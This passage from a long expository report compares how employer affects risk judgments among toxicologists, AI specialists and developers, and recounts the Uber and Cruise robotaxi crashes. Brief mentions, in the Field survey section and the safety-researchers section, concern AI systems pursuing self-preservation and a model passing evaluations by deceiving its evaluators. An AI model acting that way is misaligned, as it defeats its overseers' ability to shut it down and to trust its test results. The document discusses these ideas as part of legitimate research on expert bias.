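Toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things, are closer to the engineer's position than gamers are, because some of them work for companies that make the chemicals. Others with similar training work in universities and government, so researchers can compare how the three groups judge the same risks. Surveys since the 1980s have found that these judgments differ by employer, but researchers have had trouble explaining why. Surveys of AI specialists are newer, and most compare the specialists with the public rather than with each other.

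### Toxicologists and animal tests

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, first published in 1992, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists employed by industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. Neil and colleagues called this difference an affiliation bias, but it does not show which group is wrong.

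The clearest difference concerned animal tests, which toxicologists use to judge whether a chemical is likely to cause cancer in people. Only 22% of industry toxicologists agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans, compared with 49% of those in academia and 53% of those in government.

For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues mailed a similar questionnaire to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in March 1993, and 150 replied. The questionnaire included the same statement and a more general one about animal tests.

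| Canadian toxicologists who agreed that | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

All three groups trusted animal tests about equally in general. When the statement mentioned a finding of cancer, agreement fell by 12 or 13 points among toxicologists in universities and government and by 26 points among those in industry. The American survey had shown a similar pattern, with industry toxicologists somewhat more confident than their colleagues in animal tests generally but less confident once a test found cancer. This looks like the unequal treatment of evidence that would count against the robot engineer.

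The Canadian evidence is weak by itself. Each group had only 37 to 60 people, so the 16-point gap between industry and universities has a margin of error of about 20 points. The gap is more believable because it repeats the American result.

Industry toxicologists may also have had good reasons for their doubts. Toxicologists in every setting became more sceptical when they read about cancer, while agreement among the Canadian public rose from 60% to 82%. Toxicologists know that a rat may develop tumours at doses no person will ever meet. Those in industry had more experience of testing products and working with human subjects, so they may have seen more false alarms. The Canadian questionnaire had no matching statement about animal studies that found no cancer. If industry toxicologists had readily accepted such studies as proof of safety while academics hesitated, the case for bias would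 be much stronger.

Slovic and colleagues also showed how much toxicologists' judgements of the same evidence can differ. They gave the toxicologists a summary of four real animal studies of one chemical and asked how strongly each study suggested that the chemical caused cancer. Only eight participants agreed with the official expert panel on all four. Those who thought nuclear power very risky tended to find the evidence of cancer stronger, although the studies did not involve nuclear power.

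### Employer and politics

An earlier American study, *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (Lynn, 1986), found larger gaps. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration held hearings on a proposed standard for carcinogens. The responses led Lynn to suspect that people's scientific assumptions followed their views on regulation, and that those views followed where they worked. To find out, she interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, the specialists who monitor workplace hazards.

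| Share who agreed that | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| a substance that conclusively causes tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm | 80% | 61% | 37% |

The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the biological evidence did not settle whether thresholds existed. People therefore had to choose an assumption, and their choices tended to match their politics. Among those who believed in thresholds, 63% had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980, compared with 30% of those who did not believe in them. Believers were also about twice as likely to think that events such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had made technology seem riskier than it was (74% against 39%).

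The differences between employers remained after Lynn controlled for age, region, religion and family background. But industry scientists were also more conservative, and 74% of them had voted for Reagan. Conservative scientists may be both more likely to choose industry and more sceptical of warnings about chemicals. If so, the differences could have arisen without the job changing anyone's mind. Lynn did not report whether industry and government scientists who voted the same way still disagreed about thresholds. That comparison would also be hard to interpret, because working in industry may make people more conservative.

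Very few of the industry scientists wanted environmental rules weakened, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. Part of their disagreement with government scientists may have been about how cautious to be rather than about the facts. Two people can agree about how often animal tests give false alarms but disagree about whether a substance "should" count as a carcinogen, because one is more willing to risk banning a harmless chemical. Lynn also conducted the interviews in person, so some participants may have given their employer's position instead of their own.

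### AI specialists and the public

AI specialists are more optimistic about AI than the public is. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 experts living in the United States who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. A summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, describes the gap as "night and day". It attributes the public's anxiety to fears that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can fundamentally control it.

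In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Most respondents lived in Europe. Both groups were more pessimistic than their counterparts in Pew's survey, but the public was still more pessimistic than the practitioners. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect.

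About half of these practitioners therefore expected their own field to do more harm than good, which suggests that professional identity does not make it impossible to admit that a technology is harmful. Loakman and Lin suggest that some may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. Others may think AI in general is harmful but their own part of it is not, which the survey did not test. The participants were volunteers recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so they may differ from practitioners in general.

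In the same survey, about 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ detectably from those of the rest of the public. Practitioners' optimism about AI therefore does not seem to come simply from being the sort of person who works in technology. It could come from their knowledge of AI or from their membership of the field, since the technology workers outside AI had neither.

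Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. According to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the sample was 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, questioned in August 2026.

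These forecasts concern AI's abilities rather than its dangers, and an employee may be proud to think that the company's product will soon make great discoveries. But the survey also asked about unemployment. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Staff who wanted to protect the company's good name could have accepted the impressive forecast and denied that it would eliminate jobs, but their answers do not show this pattern.

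Staff may know more about AI than other adults do. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other adults. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. Unlike a belief about thresholds, the forecast of a Nobel-level discovery has a date, so anyone will be able to check which group was closer.

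### AI researchers in industry and universities

Researchers looking for affiliation bias in AI need to separate specialists by employer. Field (2025) did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

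| Average agreement that | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| we can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Industry and academic researchers gave similar answers. People in industry were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less likely to think that safety work wastes time. The survey included at most eighteen people from industry, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. It therefore provides no good evidence that the toxicologists' pattern holds in AI, although it was too small to rule it out. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those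 interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

The larger division was between safety researchers and everyone else, and Field suggests that much of it comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The survey also covered scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among participants who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

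This could mean that people become worried when they learn the arguments, or that worried people seek them out. The links were also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short passages. Some contained arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, and one was a news article that did not mention them. No passage had a clear effect on people's views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments to be persuaded.

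### Knowledge, self-selection and membership

Each of these gaps has at least three possible explanations. People inside a field or company may know more. Optimists may choose to work there (self-selection). Or membership may change what people believe, through identity, money or the opinions of colleagues. Identity-protective reasoning is one form of the last explanation, but a survey taken at one moment cannot separate it from the others.

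Knowledge explains part of the gap between experts and the public. Fewer than a quarter of a national American sample rejected the idea that exposure to a carcinogen makes a person likely to get cancer, compared with 83% of Canadian toxicologists. Knowledge explains less of the gap between industry and government toxicologists, who have all learned about doses. However, Slovic and colleagues found that the groups differed in how much research, risk assessment and product testing they had done, and warned that they could not tell which of these differences mattered.

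Following people through a change of job would help. Suppose that a toxicologist leaves a university for a chemical company and later goes back.

| Explanation | Before she joins | While she works there | After she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry experts know more | She agrees with her university colleagues. | Her views change as she sees new evidence, and outsiders shown that evidence change theirs too. | She keeps her new views. |
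| Optimists choose industry | She already thinks chemicals safer than her colleagues do. | Her views hardly change. | Her views hardly change. |
| Membership changes belief | She agrees with her university colleagues. | She becomes more lenient, especially towards her employer's products. | She drifts back towards her old views. |

Researchers would have to question a scientist well before she joins a company, because she might apply for the job after starting to change her mind. A merger or closure would provide a better test, since it moves people who did not choose to go. If views did change after the move, researchers would still have to separate the effect of identity from the effect of salary. They could measure how strongly new employees identify with the company, as Nauroth and colleagues did with gamers, and see whether those who identify strongly change their views more than others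 on the same pay.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for about nine months or less. If the same was true of the staff who answered the survey, at least 82% of the newer half must have expected a Nobel-level discovery, even if everyone in the other half did. Years of loyalty to the company therefore can't explain most of the gap with the public. The newcomers probably arrived with high expectations or formed them quickly. However, many may have come from other AI companies, where they could already have acquired both the knowledge and the identity, and Kedrosky's figure is only an outsider's estimate.

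A quicker design would adapt Koehler's experiment with parapsychologists. Researchers could give toxicologists in industry, universities and government the same description of an animal study, changing only whether the study found cancer. If only the industry toxicologists criticised the methods more when the study found cancer, that would be better evidence of unequal standards than the surveys provide. It would not show whether they held those standards before they took the job or learned them there.

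### Safety researchers and critics

People who warn about a technology also have identities to protect. An AI safety researcher's job, funding and friendships may depend on the danger being real, and a critic who has predicted disaster for years may be embarrassed to be wrong. Government toxicologists are in a similar position, because their agencies exist to control hazards. In Lynn's study, their views on animal tests and thresholds differed from the academics' views as much as the industry scientists' did, or nearly as much. It would be a mistake to use the government scientists' answers as a neutral standard for judging industry bias.

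The same three explanations apply to the safety researchers in Field's survey. They knew the safety literature better than other participants did. They had almost certainly selected themselves, since few people would choose a career preventing a catastrophe they thought impossible. Most came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They numbered about ten at most, so their answers may reflect that programme's outlook more than that of safety researchers in general.

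Membership of their field may have strengthened the safety researchers' views too. If the danger of AI has become one of the field-defining beliefs that Kahan described, their agreement is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Knowing terms such as instrumental convergence may be partly a sign of belonging to the field. A sceptic could also apply Field's argument about unfamiliarity to them and attribute their views to gaps in their knowledge, because they knew somewhat less than other participants about some technical concepts in machine learning.

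Some people both build AI and fear it. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and that is now worth $1 trillion and losing allies who helped to make it. An employee who considers herself careful might take the general danger very seriously and still trust her own company's models too much. Asking staff at several companies to judge the same test results, with the developer's name changed, could reveal this bias, which a survey about AI as a whole would miss.

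Safety researchers are harder to test for bias against reassuring evidence. A model that is good at deception might pass an evaluation by deceiving the evaluators, so a finding of no deception may deserve less weight than an equally careful finding that another model deceived its users. A researcher who accepts the second finding and doubts the first is therefore not necessarily biased. Those testing for bias can partly get around this problem by asking her beforehand what result would make her less worried, and how much less. If she names a test, the model passes it, and she then finds new faults in the test, her objections deserve the same suspicion as the robot engineer's.

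## How software and AI developers explain their share of responsibility

In the surveys, researchers asked toxicologists and AI specialists how dangerous a technology is. But a developer can admit a danger and still believe that someone else should deal with it. The robot engineer might accept the accident report and then say that the warehouse should have trained its staff better, or that her managers would never have let her slow the robots down. Researchers have mostly studied such answers through long interviews with small groups of developers. Many of the answers resemble the justifications on Bandura's list, but some probably describe the developers' jobs accurately.

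### Leaving it to the user

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that were developing AI for uses such as health care, factories and vehicles. All six agreed that ethics was useful to their organisation but said that their development practices did not take it into account. Five worried that their systems might cause harm, and most could name something they had done about it. One tried to design the system so that even its wrong decisions would be harmless. But they felt that once they had taken such precautions, it was up to users to keep themselves safe, and that a doctor, for example, had to make an informed decision about what the software suggested.

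Vakkuri and colleagues saw a contradiction here, because the developers also thought users were not technical enough to benefit from seeing how the systems worked. A paper-mill worker who cannot tell how the software reached a suggestion will have trouble catching its mistakes. But with only six people, it is hard to know how many held both views. The developer who said most plainly that operators "don't really know what happens inside the system" was also the only one who did not express concern about harm.

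American developers of health-care software gave similar answers. In *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people at 15 organisations that were building tools to predict, for example, which patients would return to hospital. As a group, the developers named many possible harms, including that the tools might direct care away from people who needed it, disadvantage some racial groups or wear staff out with alarms. Some then described limits to their own responsibility, arguing that the benefits justified the risks or that clinicians should understand the algorithm and catch its errors. Others left the risks to regulation, although the developers generally knew little about the rules that applied to their products.

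Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* describes the doctoral research of Tricia Griffin, who argues that developers make moral decisions with their code. In 2022 Griffin interviewed 40 developers from several industries and countries. Several saw their systems as neutral tools and thought any ethical question was about how people used them. But when they described their daily work, they talked about deciding how much fairness to trade for safety, or which data to throw away. Users cannot make those choices later, and often do not know that developers made them.

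Leaving a decision to the user can be reasonable if the user has a realistic chance of catching the fault, as a doctor might by examining the patient. Specialists now seem to expect little of users. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts rated who was responsible for dealing with 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, the median rating was that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible, while users were never rated more than moderately responsible. One expert's reason was that developers choose a model's design and default settings. These ratings concern a different kind of product from the factory software of 2019, so they do not show that the earlier developers were wrong about their own users.

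### Many hands

Developers can also point to each other. When many people contribute to a result, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible, which philosophers call the "problem of many hands". *Excuses, excuses* (2025) examines the excuses this problem gives AI developers. The article argues that developers are central to the business and science of AI, but that the market treats them as if they had no moral part in it and lets them avoid thinking about their responsibilities. It calls this morally unjustifiable.

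Drawing on earlier interview studies, the article argues that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role. But they lack a community of colleagues to examine their choices, and many work in places that make it hard to act on their conscience. On this view, employers have made it easy for developers to use "many hands" as an excuse, though it is a poor one.

Individual developers often give more than one account of their responsibility. A developer whom *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) calls Divya said in 2021 that responsibility for biased systems did not necessarily lie with a specific group. She added that only developers who understood how the data had been processed could "obliterate" the bias. Another developer, Manish, argued in 2023 that his colleagues could not deflect responsibility onto the data.

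In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues examined moral engagement and disengagement among health-care developers. According to *Mildred Cho, PhD*, a University of Pittsburgh profile of one of the researchers, some developers distanced themselves from possible harms, while others felt responsible for preventing them. Some were torn about how much one person inside a company could be expected to do. The researchers identified eight kinds of statement that played down harm or deflected responsibility. Of the 40 developers, 70% also said something that showed moral engagement, but most of these remarks showed only awareness of a moral issue.

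### Engineers who say they cannot act

*Who Governs the Builders?*, a paper by University of Manchester computer scientist Alessia Vlasceanu, provides the strongest recent support for the structural explanation. Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to (University of Manchester, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, 2026).

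The engineers blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Vlasceanu said that raising concerns damaged people's careers. The researchers describe the engineers as having "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and conclude that more training for individuals will make little difference unless companies change what they reward and how staff can raise concerns.

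If this is right, identity-protective reasoning explains little about why these engineers failed to act. They could describe their systems' faults to a stranger, and some already had a remedy in mind, so they had not persuaded themselves that the systems were harmless.

Other research describes similar obstacles. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that people who raise ethical issues in technology companies take a great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. Griffin (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, lists barriers that include incentives favouring profit and prestige and a lack of time for reflection and discussion. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that researchers may be fully aware that their civilian work could end up in military or surveillance systems and still have no way to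 influence how others use their results.

However, not all developers say they lack authority. Griffin asked her participants whether they could pause a project, or remove part of a live system, while someone investigated a possible harm. She also asked whether developers in their role should be able to.

| Answer | Can you do this? | Should developers be able to? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 | 16 |
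| Only by raising it with a manager | 13 | 18 |
| No | 7 | 1 |
| Not asked | 3 | 5 |

Nearly half of those who answered said they could step in themselves. Three developers said they would step in even without permission, and seven pointed to cases in which developers had stopped a project for ethical reasons. About half also thought developers should only be able to raise the matter, so many who lacked the power to intervene may not have wanted it. Their reasons were that seniority should matter and that removing part of a live system could itself cause harm.

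These answers are compatible with the Manchester interviews. An engineer may have formal permission to stop a project but know that she would lose a promotion by using it. Or she may be able to stop the project but not get the six extra weeks of testing that would make it safe. But the answers are evidence against a general claim that developers are powerless.

### Developers who share a moral purpose

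In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) chose a field whose members are strongly committed to a moral cause, because in most companies the pressure to make money is an obvious explanation for ignoring harm. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including software developers, researchers, charity workers and law enforcement officers.

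The researchers distinguish two ways in which a recognised concern went unaddressed. In one, which they call constrained action, people had decided what was right but lacked the means to do it. One participant was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and believed that doing this responsibly required spending time with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it. The participant's fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, and the participant lost motivation and never finished the prototype.

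Others shifted responsibility to the technology's users or the courts. A technology developer argued that a creator can never know how people will apply a technology, so its ethics are a matter for the "applicator". Another participant, who worked with intelligence from the dark web, said that after several layers of checking, the decision was up to the courts. Do-Ngoc and Carmel object that the builders' early choices limit what anyone can find out later. For instance, some systems treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A court that sees only the resulting lead may have no way of knowing this.

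Some people did not seem to recognise a concern. When the interviewer asked someone involved in trafficking investigations whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, the person replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry", without citing a constraint or offering an excuse. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think people notice the concerns that fit their institution's purpose and may lack the words to describe others.

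An institution's purpose did not determine what everyone in it thought. One participant, who worked with dark-web intelligence, considered strict data protection a hindrance to the cause. Another, who built tools for police and border agencies, thought that identifying individuals made a system much riskier, and accepted that avoiding it would limit investigations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that the second participant's academic background may explain the difference, but two people with different jobs are far too few to establish this. The second participant also proposed a model of victims' vulnerability, but few people adopted it.

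A few participants turned their concerns into design features. One organisation's chatbot for possible victims of abuse required no account, had a button for leaving quickly and erased the session after two hours of inactivity, in case an abuser was watching. The organisation wanted these features, so the developers' success is also some evidence for the structural explanation.

### Why interviews cannot decide

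Suppose the robot engineer tells an interviewer that she knew the brakes were late but that nobody would have let her slow the robots down. The interviewer can't tell from this statement alone which of four cases is true. Her managers may indeed have been unwilling, and she may have badly wanted to slow the robots. They may have been unwilling but she never wanted to slow them, in which case the constraint was real but does not explain why she did nothing. She may be wrong about her managers but sincerely believe what she says because she never asked them. Or she may know that they would have agreed.

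Blaming the organisation can also protect an engineer's professional identity, because she can admit the harm and still see herself as a careful engineer. This works best if she takes more pride in her profession than in her employer. *Identity Claims that Underlie Ethical Awareness and Action* (Chivukula, Hasib and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 12 technology practitioners about times when they had felt ethically uncomfortable at work. They described their own roles in eight ways, including follower of policy, member of a profession and activist. An engineer who sees herself as a follower of policy could feel that she had behaved responsibly once she had obeyed the rules, while an activist with the same authority would probably feel that she had failed.

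A developer's explanation may be true, as may the excuses on Bandura's list. If she says that clinicians will check the software's predictions, the hospital may have agreed that they would. To classify her statement correctly, a researcher would need to know what the contract said, how the ward was staffed and what the clinicians could see on their screens.

The people who agree to these interviews may be unusual too. Nichol and colleagues approached 76 people for their 2023 study, and 40 took part. Developers who care about ethics are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it, which would make awareness look more common than it is. Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge that they studied how people interpreted and justified their work but did not observe the work itself.

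The robot engineer's emails might show whether she asked for a lower speed and what answer she got. A promotion would provide another test. If she gains the power to recall robots and still does nothing about the next late-braking report, lack of authority was probably not her only reason. Nichol and colleagues' 2023 study included 16 senior managers, but more senior participants did not seem to have a better appreciation of harms and possible responses. This is only weak evidence against the structural explanation, since the sample was small and the study compared what people understood rather than what they did.

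The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey, which would show how many engineers feel powerless but not how many actually are powerless. Questions about particular events, such as what happened the last time an engineer asked for a delay, would be more useful than questions about attitudes. Existing questionnaires may also be unsuitable. *The Dark Web of Machiavellianism and Psychopathy* (Maftei, Holman and Elenescu, 2022) measured moral disengagement among 114 Romanian IT employees, using statements about matters such as teasing colleagues and stealing from work. Someone could reject all of those statements and still dismiss every report of harm from a product.

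### Telling programmers that bias is not their job

*‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) tested whether beliefs about responsibility affect what developers intend to do. The experiment randomly assigned 263 computer programmers living in the United States to read one of two short texts, both presented as the consensus of leading AI experts.

One text said that a programmer's role is mainly technical, that companies, governments and specialist teams are responsible for preventing bias, and that autonomous systems will eventually be held responsible for their own decisions. The other said that the role is both technical and ethical, that programmers share the responsibility for preventing bias, and that machines cannot be held responsible because people design them. The researchers based the texts on two theories, that technology follows its own course and that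 people direct it, but most of the wording was about whose job it is to prevent bias.

The programmers then rated nine statements about their intentions, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also answered four questions about whether society should try to make groups more equal, and the researchers used these answers to divide the programmers into two halves.

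| Average intention to correct bias | Told it is not their responsibility | Told they share the responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| All programmers | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Less egalitarian half | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| More egalitarian half | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The text made a large difference to the less egalitarian programmers and almost none to the others. The dividing line was 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so the less egalitarian half included people who mildly supported equality. The more egalitarian half already had high scores, which left less room for the shared-responsibility text to raise them, but the other text had plenty of room to lower them and did not. Being told "this is not your job" may mostly affect people who were not keen to do it anyway. That would fit motivated reasoning, because they would be accepting an excuse that suited them. Another possibility is that the less egalitarian programmers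 had weaker opinions on the subject and gave more weight to the experts.

Everyone in the experiment read a text before answering the questions, so it is impossible to tell whether one text increased people's sense of duty or the other reduced it. The questions came straight after an apparent expert consensus, and agreeing had no consequences for participants, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also measured intentions in a short online survey rather than behaviour at work. None of the programmers had learned that something they built had hurt anyone, so their professional identity was under little threat.

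The researchers also asked whether programmers are capable of correcting bias in AI. Those who had read that bias was not their responsibility gave an average answer of 4.66, compared with 5.18 among those who had read that they shared responsibility for it. Both texts said that programmers cannot control the decisions of fully autonomous systems, so what people read about their duty seems to have changed what they thought programmers could do. A developer who tells an interviewer that she could not have prevented a harm may therefore be sincere but still underestimate what she could have done, because her company has always told her that preventing it was someone else's job.

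## Robotaxi crashes at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Interviewers mostly have to rely on what developers tell them, but after a crash, investigators can also read the car's logs and the messages staff sent one another that night. Crashes involving robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, have left some unusually detailed records of this kind. Bias is still hard to identify in these cases because the companies' usual defence, that a human caused the crash or that humans drive worse, is often true.

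### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

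The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. With each change, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency. After that second, the car could no longer stop in time, and they had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

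The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did, and it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made this cut less than five months before the crash, and that its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

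Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The operator in Tempe had no say in how the software tracked pedestrians or when it braked, but she was the last person who could have prevented the crash.

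The safety driver bears some blame even if she was a moral crumple zone, because she was watching a television show when her job was to watch the road. However, the NTSB described her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber had relied on her to make up for its software's known limits without doing enough to keep her attentive. The software also kept discarding its record of where Herzberg had been, which the driver's mistake does not explain.

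Uber's engineers changed the software after the crash, which suggests they accepted that it was at fault. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber also put a second operator back in each car. The investigators did not study whether pride had affected the engineers' judgement before the crash, so the Tempe crash is better evidence about who takes the blame than about why engineers miss a danger.

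### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The records from Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), show much more about what people were thinking. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her beneath it, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

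Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after hitting a person head-on but to pull over after some less serious collisions. This car's software wrongly registered the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) disputes the first point and argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

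Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how staff had dealt with officials after the crash. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the resulting report, which is detailed enough to reconstruct events hour by hour, with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

| Time | Event |
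|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m., 2 October | The crash |
| 12:16 a.m., 3 October | Communications staff draft a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer, Matt Wood, tells a chat channel with 77 employees in it that the car moved again, apparently with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the movement |
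| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to a 45-second video that includes the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator |
| 11:30 a.m. | Staff brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permit |
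| 3:30 p.m. | Staff brief San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials |

Some people may have known about the dragging sooner. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the car, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. According to notes from an internal review, one of the staff monitoring the cars remotely from Arizona said of the impact, "You could see and hear the bumps," and another saw the car pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) infers that this team knew of the dragging almost at once. Quinn Emanuel was more cautious because it could not interview the two operators, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never settled what the team had seen.

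### Why staff kept stressing the other driver

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car, and neither they nor a fire department statement mentioned the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, and its leaders were keen to correct the story. The company was trying to expand in San Francisco, so bad publicity could be expensive.

Their private messages also suggest that they felt personally attacked. Shortly before midnight, the head of government affairs wrote that Cruise was fighting with its arms tied if it was afraid to release "an exonerating video". A colleague replied that they were "under siege". Neither yet knew about the dragging, and they were right that a human driver had caused the first collision.

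Their actions after learning about the dragging are harder to defend. At the 6:45 meeting, leaders considered correcting the company's statement. One person recalled that they left it unchanged because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop and showing them a video that ended before the dragging. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

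The Nissan driver's guilt served a similar purpose to a moral crumple zone, though the term doesn't quite fit because the driver was not operating an automated system. The driver was guilty, and that mattered, but while people were discussing it, they were not asking why the robotaxi had driven on.

### Leaving the video to speak for itself

Cruise staff prepared for the NHTSA briefing that morning. According to the notes, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case regulators asked about it. They planned to play the full video without pointing out the dragging, then take questions. Several interviewees described this approach with the phrase "the video speaks for itself".

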